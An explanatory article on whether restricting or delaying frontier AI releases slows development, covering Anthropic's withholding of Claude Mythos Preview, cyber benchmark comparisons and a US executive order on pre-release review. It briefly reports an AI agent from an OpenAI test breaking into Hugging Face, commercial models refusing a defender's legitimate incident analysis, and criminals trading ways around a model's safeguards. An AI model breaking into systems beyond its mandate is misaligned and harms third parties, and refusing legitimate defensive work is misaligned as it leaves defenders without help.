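# Race dynamics and whether restricting or delaying frontier AI releases slows development

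## How a release restriction could slow development, or fail to

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, build most of these models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. A company trains a model on a very large number of specialised chips, sells access to it, and spends the income, along with investors' money, on training a better one.

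The leading models are close in strength, so every developer has reason to fear that time spent on caution will give someone else the lead. The resulting pressure to move faster or take more risk is usually called race dynamics, and governments feel it too. Even so, some companies and governments held models back in 2026. Anthropic kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public in April. In June the US government made Anthropic suspend two models and asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of another. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that America was departing from a winning strategy "at our peril", Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported. He assumes that holding back a finished model slows the country that made it, but whether it does depends on what the restriction delays.

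### Four events in a model's life

Training ends when the developer stops adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Internal use starts when the developer's staff begin using the model in their work. A limited release gives access to a small approved group outside the company, and a general release gives access to anyone willing to sign up or pay.

These dates can be far apart, as they were for the Mythos models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic began a limited release six weeks later, on 7 April, giving selected technology partners access under the name Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start before similar hacking abilities spread.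 In June, Anthropic made a model in the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, it came with safeguards that hand risky questions to an older model.

There is precedent for long internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Internal use can also begin before training ends, as it did when Anthropic gave its staff early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff keep using a model after its release, which is why *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internal deployment by the privileged work a model does inside a company, such as research on new models, whether or not outsiders can use it too.

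A release restriction is any rule, order, request or company decision that delays, narrows or withdraws outside access to a finished model. A development pause applies earlier in the process, halting or delaying training or capabilities research.

| Event | Release restriction on a finished model | Development pause before the next model |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Already past | Later |
| Internal use | Usually unchanged | Later |
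| Limited release | Later, or unchanged if the release is staged | Later |
| General release | Later | Later |

A staged release begins with a small approved group and widens afterwards, so it delays only general availability. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, promised general availability "in the coming weeks" after a preview for partners whose names the government had seen. Release restrictions can also affect a company's internal use of a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the June order against Fable 5 may have interrupted internal use, though not development.

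A release restriction leaves the training of the *next* model alone. If it slows that training, it does so indirectly.

### How blocked release could slow the developer

The most obvious way a restriction could slow development is by reducing developers' revenue. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, in an essay that Willison quotes, argues that a developer earns back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball adds that the companies building data centres are counting on customers worldwide, and that nobody would spend $100 billion to serve a hundred approved firms.

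Several steps connect lost sales to slower research. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to pay for some computing power, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next round. If a restriction keeps a product off the market, investors have no earnings to judge by. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple model of the last step, from computing power to AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, roughly the length of task that an AI system can complete, and assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing power. Under those assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper acknowledges that this is contestable, because it rules out the possibility that AI could improve its own software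 fast enough to do without more chips.

Over a few weeks, a release restriction seems unlikely to slow development by reducing a company's revenue. According to the reading of Anthropic's share prospectus in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, and a company with that much cash does not stop experiments over a bad month. The forecasting firm FutureSearch judged that the June suspension left most of Anthropic's business untouched because its fast-growing coding product ran on other models. In FutureSearch's financial forecasts, nearly all the damage fell in unlikely, extreme outcomes. Lost revenue matters more over a year or longer, because the same prospectus lists about $800 billion in computing commitments, far more than the cash Anthropic holds.

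A restriction could affect development through expectations sooner than through lost sales. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over releases creates "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors may value the whole sector less. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear of a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. Prospectuses list even remote risks, so the warning is poor evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would lose.

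Blocking a release also deprives the developer of what it would learn from users. Customers bring problems that internal tests don't contain, and records of their sessions can become training data. The AI Futures Project considers this important enough that *How to pace the US frontier* proposes barring companies from training on any customer data during a slowdown. The loss is probably smaller in fields where the developer's own staff can find a model's faults. Anthropic, for example, employs many programmers who can test a model's coding, but presumably fewer surgeons who can test its knowledge of surgery. A limited release would still provide some of this feedback and data.

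A release restriction could also slow development by reducing competitive pressure. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described to Axios a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between labs and credited competitive pressure with some of the field's speed. Anthropic's chief executive concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If new models reach the market later, rivals may feel less need to hurry. In formal models of races, this is an equilibrium question because each competitor's speed depends on the others'. The restriction would have to cover most competitors to ease this pressure. An order that binds only American companies would still leave them competing with Chinese ones, and a company that must delay a release for a month while a rival sells may well work harder to catch up.

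### How it could leave the pace unchanged, or raise it

AI companies use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference, which means running trained models to answer requests, and the other half for research and training. These uses compete, and a source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* (2026) that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that deployment and development "trade off directly" as long as chips are scarce.

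Blocking a release can free chips for research. Suppose a company splits its computing power evenly between research and serving customers, and the withheld model would have added enough demand to fill a fifth of the serving half, or a tenth of the total. Moving that tenth to research would raise the research budget from 50 to 60 percent of capacity, an increase of one fifth. In practice the gain would often be smaller, because customers who cannot have the new model keep using the old one and some capacity cannot be moved. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to switch those machines to research.

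Some proposals for slowing AI use the same trade-off in the opposite direction, by shifting resources from research to serving customers. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government make companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, on outside customers. A minimum of 100 percent would leave no capacity for training and so amount to a development pause. The think tank IFP likewise proposes shifting resources from dangerous kinds of automated research towards inference and new applications. By that logic, a ban on serving customers is an odd way to slow development, because it removes the activity that competes with research for computing power.

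Continued internal use matters more, and its importance is growing. Developers use their best models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next ones. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this loop the core of its business plan. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal deployment "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it" because how a company uses a model internally determines which products exist later, and when.

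*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public access to a model doesn't interrupt development, because the company can still use the model in its own research to help build a stronger one, then do the same with that one. The essay says the delay only widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can see, which gives society less warning and concentrates power. It tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use are delayed too. It makes one serious exception, for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe in the near term, and concedes that delaying releases might be a political first step towards a real slowdown.

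Companies may withhold models from release without a government order. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected public release. If the first group is right, a restriction on such models would sometimes prohibit releases that companies did not intend to make.

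### What withholding does to everyone else

A release restriction can slow the leader's rivals even if it doesn't slow the leader. Without access to the leader's model, rivals can't distill it, which means collecting its answers to many questions and training their own model to produce similar ones. Distillation can pass on part of the stronger model's ability. Rivals also can't test the model to see which of its abilities are worth imitating, or use it as an assistant in their own research.

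*Beware delaying public deployment* considers this help to rivals plausibly the largest drawback of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. The AI Futures Project cites the same help as a reason to slow American development, since Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A release restriction alone leaves them weaker models to distil, but the strong model is still on the company's servers and still worth stealing. Withholding one model also makes little difference to rivals if another company sells one about as good.

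Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to restrict. Once copies have spread, no order can recall them all, so a restriction works only before publication. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that researchers who lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model may still be unable to use it.

How far followers are behind is usually measured by the capability lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such figures are ambiguous when models are withheld, because the lag can be counted from when the leader reaches a level internally or from when it releases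 the model. If a leader reaches some level internally in February and releases the model in June, and a follower matches it in August, the lag is six months counted from February but two months counted from June.

### A hypothetical sum

A small calculation helps to keep the size of the effect in view. Suppose a restriction lasts R days, and a share s of the developer's normal progress depends on having its newest model in public hands. During the restriction, work on the next model continues at (1 − s) of its usual rate. After R days the developer has done (1 − s) × R days' worth of work, and the next model is late by the difference:

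delay = s × R

The suspension that began in June 2026 lasted 19 days. If each day of suspension delays the developer's next model by 0.1 days (s = 0.1), that model comes 1.9 days late. If s is 0.5, it comes 9.5 days late. Both values of s are invented, and the true value could be lower or higher. If the chips freed by a restriction help the developer more than the lost revenue and feedback hurt it, s is negative and the restriction speeds the developer up.

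The calculation also treats s as fixed, which it surely is not. A company with large cash reserves would barely notice losing two weeks of sales but would notice losing a year's, so s should grow with R. The calculation also treats the delay as permanent. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which discusses limits on training, points out that a restriction leads to a later burst of progress if it ends suddenly and developers can then return to where they would have been. Developers could make up some of the 1.9 or 9.5 days in the same way.

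If a developer stopped all research and training, s would be 1 and a nineteen-day pause would delay development by nineteen days. Real pauses are narrower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a six-week delay to the start of one large training run, with other research continuing. The median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities was only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the pause, though Lifland thinks the model understates the effect a little. A small effect is plausible because final training runs took just 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Lifland's modelling showed a much larger effect from waiting 14 days before letting each new model assist in research. If the developer kept this up throughout the period of rapid automation, it delayed full automation of AI research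 by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts carry wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the most important date to track is when a developer starts using a model internally.

### What would count as evidence

A delay of two days, or even ten, is hard to detect from outside. Any claim that a restriction slowed development depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The best anyone can do is state the assumed alternative openly and check it against three kinds of record.

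Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can be compared with the developer's announced schedule or its usual interval between models. But models run late for many reasons. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* sorted late and missing European releases by cause and found nine cases where the main cause appeared to be something other than regulation, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. A late release of the restricted model is also weak evidence that development has slowed, because the restriction itself delays the release. The release date of the developer's next model is better evidence.

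Dated test scores for a company's internal models, showing when each model reached its score, would be better evidence if compared with the trend before the restriction. Outsiders seldom get this data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess. Scores published on release day show the level a model has reached, but not when it reached it. Even a complete series of internal scores would need correcting for new chips and staff that arrived in the same months.

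Public tests can track how far rivals lag behind the leader, and this lag can be compared with the lag before the restriction. If it shrinks, the leader may have slowed down, or rivals may have sped up for unrelated reasons. The leader may also have kept its usual pace in private while its public product stayed the same, in which case the restriction reduced the measured lag without slowing development.

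## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld by its maker in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was general-purpose but unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, but the decision to withhold it was the company's own. The case therefore shows what a release restriction does when the developer chooses it and keeps using the model internally, as Anthropic's staff had done since February.

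### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Maintainers had patched these flaws by the time of the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the flaw in the meantime.

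Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so Anthropic could still earn money from the withheld model. The programme grew to roughly 200 organisations, which by late May had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. This was its first model card for a model it wasn't releasing commercially, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out.

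Anthropic considered rivals in the decision from the start. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and wanted defenders to fix what they could before then. It also said that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. The plan did not call for slower development. Anthropic intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually offer Mythos-class models at scale.

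### How long the exclusivity lasted

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A competitor following that trend would have matched it around November, but OpenAI took about two weeks, releasing GPT-5.5 to the public around 23 April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, soon ran GPT-5.5 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference that means very little with so few runs. No earlier model had finished the attack.

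Later tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show that Anthropic kept part of its lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests how powerful an exploit a model can build from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led with 70.5 percent to Mythos Preview's 65.6 percent.

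On 7 May, often treated as the date Anthropic's exclusivity ended, OpenAI began giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted teams that protect critical infrastructure. The new version was hardly more capable, though. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained it mainly to refuse less. The public GPT-5.5 would not write a working exploit for a published flaw. Vetted defenders could get a version that would, and GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run the exploit against a live target. The change was that some defenders now had a second supplier for work that other versions refused.

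Anthropic partly lifted its restriction on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Sivesind describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with guardrails added. Three days after the release, the US government ordered both models offline.

| Event in 2026 | Days after 7 April | What outsiders gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, about 23 April | about 16 | A near-equal model for anyone, with safeguards against writing exploits |
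| GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | 30 | A more permissive version for vetted defenders |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | Anthropic's newer model for anyone, with risky requests diverted |
| GLM-5.2 weights, 16 June | 70 | A weaker Chinese model that anyone can download and modify |

Anthropic was therefore alone at this level for 16 days after the announcement on 7 April, or about 58 days counting from the start of internal use on 24 February. These figures don't measure how long attackers had to wait, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse. A criminal who could not get around them gained nothing from its release on 23 April.

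The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 and, fearing misuse, released in stages over the following months, starting with a small version. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a replication of the same size but decided against publishing it. On 22 August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released theirs, 75 days before OpenAI released the original. They had a published method, and the model cost little to train. In 2026, by contrast, the company that caught up with Anthropic was OpenAI, a competitor of similar size, which must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement.

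That timing also makes it unlikely that Anthropic's restraint sped OpenAI up or slowed it down. Anthropic's own release schedule shows no obvious gap either. On 7 April its best model after Mythos Preview was Claude Opus 4.6. By 22 June outside testers were working with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been released and were no longer available. Anthropic may have started training all of these models before April, but the releases rule out a long interruption. The bigger consequence was political. Mythos Preview's hacking ability prompted the White House to prepare the June executive order on pre-release review.

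### Two evaluations of a Chinese model

In late June, during the debate in Washington over restrictions on American models, Axios reported that two evaluations showed Chinese systems had "already caught up to the best U.S. models on cybersecurity". If so, withholding Mythos had gained at most ten weeks. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry ran the evaluations, both on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

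Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) covers a single kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. A website has this flaw when it fetches a record by its number without checking that the record belongs to the person asking, so that changing the number in the address reveals someone else's data. Semgrep had models look for such flaws in real open-source applications and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

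F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37 percent with Opus 4.6 and 28 percent with the newer Opus models. GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent in OpenAI's coding tool. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, despite the title.

Oddly, newer Claude models did worse than an older one. The software around each model probably explains much of the ranking. GPT-5.5's score rose from 20 to 61 percent when Semgrep put it inside Semgrep's own system, which lists the places in an application where such flaws can occur and points the model at them. Semgrep warned that its result came from "one task, one dataset, one run" and rejected the conclusion that open-weight models in general had caught up.

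Graphistry tested how well models investigate security incidents. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, the best result for an open-weight model and level with some proprietary set-ups, while Claude Opus solved 35 inside Graphistry's own software. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concludes that the two tests support a narrow claim about assisted security analysis, but do not show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at building exploits or running attacks. Graphistry also suspected that Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not reply when Axios asked about this. If the suspicion is right, it helps the case for withholding, because both models were on public sale and Mythos Preview was not.

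*Chinese AI model catches up to U.S. frontier labs on cybersecurity capabilities* (Hemmadi, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers considered GLM-5.2 just as good as Mythos at finding bugs, though not at other tasks. Government testers found a large gap when they tested more than bug finding. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks.

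By Z.ai's own figures, which KrASIA reports, its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent in August on CyberGym, a test of finding and verifying flaws, against 83.8 for Mythos 5. It was still well behind on ExploitBench, at 54.4 percent to 78.0. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that when Semgrep repeated its own test, the newer models came close to the frontier but did not reach it. Chinese developers thus seem to have needed about four months to match Mythos-class models at finding flaws, and seem to need longer to match them at exploiting flaws.

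Z.ai then restricted a release too, though less than Anthropic had. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Whom withholding delays

Commey argues that withholding a model can delay the people it is meant to protect for longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. Counting the days until a rival catches up does not capture this difference. State agencies and organised criminals can steal a model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. A volunteer who maintains open-source software often has none of these options.

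In Commey's mathematical model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each obtain an adequate substitute at a random time while the developer withholds the original. The chance of getting one in any short period is constant. Adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. The baseline values are 0.95 and 0.70 per year, which give adversaries an average wait of 1.05 years and defenders one of 1.43 years. Commey then adds up the time for which each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate ρ:

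A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, A is 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 years for defenders. A always rises with λ, so withholding favours adversaries exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D, which is the acquisition-rate condition. This condition concerns averages, so defenders may still acquire the capability first in any single case.

The same rates determine whom a public release would help most. Release makes a difference only to groups that have not found a substitute, and the probability that a group has not found one by time t is e^(−λt). After one year at the baseline rates, release raises the chance of having the capability by 50 percentage points for defenders and 39 for adversaries. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, release adds about 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders.

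This does not settle whether a developer should release a model, because a third group, opportunistic attackers, has almost no access to substitutes and gains nearly the full capability from a public release. Nobody can recall published weights, either. Commey weighs these harms against the benefits of wider access in a measure of social welfare and compares four policies.

| Policy | What the developer does | Welfare at baseline | Share of 2,048 settings in which it is best |
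|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model and decides who may use it | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

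The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for thirteen inputs, so they are not probabilities. Widening or narrowing those ranges moves the share for controlled access between 7.7 and 32.3 percent. The best window at baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey advises against treating that as a recommendation because it is so close to the model's two-year maximum.

Project Glasswing began as controlled access with the purpose of a defender-first window. Such a window works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

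P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts a year. The window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and even an endless one would succeed no more than one time in nine. With the baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) and the 63 days between Glasswing's launch and Fable 5, the probability of success is about 33 percent. This is a rough illustration, since the rates are invented and Fable 5 was a guarded product rather than a set of published weights.

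Two of the model's assumptions fit the Mythos case badly. One is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but GLM-5.2 became available to both on the same day. The other is that a substitute is either adequate or not, but GLM-5.2 was competitive at finding one type of flaw and poor at building exploits. Commey acknowledges both simplifications and lists what would have to be measured for a real decision, including how long adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to get from access to a working patch. The model also starts with a finished AI system, so it doesn't address how fast a developer builds the next one.

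Safeguards have hindered a defender in at least one real case. In July 2026, an AI agent from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's security team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the logs contained real exploit code. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey cautions that this is a single incident, with no measure of how often such refusals happen or how much difference GLM-5.2 made.

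### The case for withholding

The government tests don't support critics who took GLM-5.2 as proof that restriction had failed. In June the best downloadable model was about as capable as what Anthropic had sold to the public in February, and it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on exploits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that defenders had perhaps six to twelve months before comparable abilities became widely available. Sivesind wrote that this had happened "inside of six weeks", but Amodei's estimate looks more accurate, at least for exploits, the more dangerous half of the skill.

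Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already swapping ways around GLM-5.2's safeguards, but that many AI-written exploits were poor and most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at scale. These less skilled criminals have the most to gain from an AI model that writes working exploits for them. They are the opportunistic attackers in Commey's model, where controlled access is the best policy in 38.2 percent of settings in the top quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, against 2.5 percent in the bottom quarter.

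AISI makes a related argument that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the strongest systems time to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. By that standard, Glasswing should be judged by how many flaws its members fixed, but the figure of 10,000 by late May counts vulnerabilities found. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sivesind that many organisations were already finding flaws faster than they could repair them. If so, a few weeks' head start mainly protects organisations that can patch quickly, and smaller ones would need longer.

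A developer could also give defenders a head start without withholding a model from nearly everyone. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and relaxed them for defenders whose identity it had checked. This reached more defenders but depended on the safeguards working. Anthropic moved in that direction on 6 October 2026, when it opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access. Any qualifying security professional can apply, and Anthropic said that Glasswing's members would move into one of the levels.

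## The US executive order on pre-release review

Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos Preview. By May 2026 some officials in Washington wanted the government to see such models before other outsiders did. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements with frontier developers under which CAISI could test models before release. The planned executive order added a classified test, a fixed period of early access and a government role in choosing the first outside users. Fear of losing ground to China nearly stopped the order and probably shortened the review in the version that President Trump signed on 2 June.

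### The cancelled signing

The White House showed companies a draft of the order on 19 May. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers would submit certain frontier models for review at least 90 days before release and give operators of critical infrastructure early access. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a commentary on the final order, describes the draft's window as "up to 90 days", which would make 90 days the maximum rather than the minimum. Participation was voluntary either way. Some in the industry wanted a 14-day window.

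The next day the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026).

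David Sacks had called Trump that morning. He said that companies were already cooperating and that federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States against China, according to Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that several chief executives could not make the ceremony, and another who said that Trump "just hates regulation". These accounts could all be true, but a scheduling problem would not explain why the White House then cut the review period by two thirds.

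Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary review. They had the strongest hacking models at the time, so they were likely to face review first. Their support suggests that they expected the delay to be small, or expected worse treatment without agreed rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement wanted testing to be mandatory.

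Trump signed a revised order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* lists two changes to the review process: a window of 30 days instead of 90, and a new clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The clause was probably not new, since Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted it from a leaked draft on 26 May, a week before the signing. The shorter window is therefore the only clear concession to the argument about China.

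### How review works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a three-stage review process.

The agencies first set a threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that crosses it becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

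A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order sets no maximum time between this limited release and general release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days after the government first sees a model.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. According to Commey's analysis of Mythos, defenders like these may wait longest for a substitute when a developer withholds a model.

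Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order has no penalty for refusing review and no procedure for blocking a model that reviewers consider dangerous. It also gives developers no legal protection. A standard clause near the end says the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not use it to make the government finish within 30 days.

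Many critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites two later events as evidence. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Section 3(c) did not prevent this because it restricts only what Section 3 authorises, and export controls rest on other powers.

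Frazier and Rozenshtein observe that under a voluntary scheme, a lab that takes part "ships later than one that doesn't". If every American developer feels obliged to take part, this disadvantage largely disappears among them, but they still lose time to foreign rivals.

The number of models the process will cover is also uncertain. Sacks wrote, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), that the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to an update like the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The order's text contains no such limit. If the threshold is a fixed score, every later model that beats it will qualify, however small its improvement over the previous model, until the NSA raises the threshold.

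### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished on time, with a seven-page document dated 31 July. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the text, the test metrics or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Companies may submit closed models, whose parameters they keep private, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models after their release. Chinese developers are outside the scheme. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, which the administration could restrict through procurement rules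 or trade law. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption might help Chinese open-source companies. But American open-weight developers are also exempt, so the burden falls only on closed American models.

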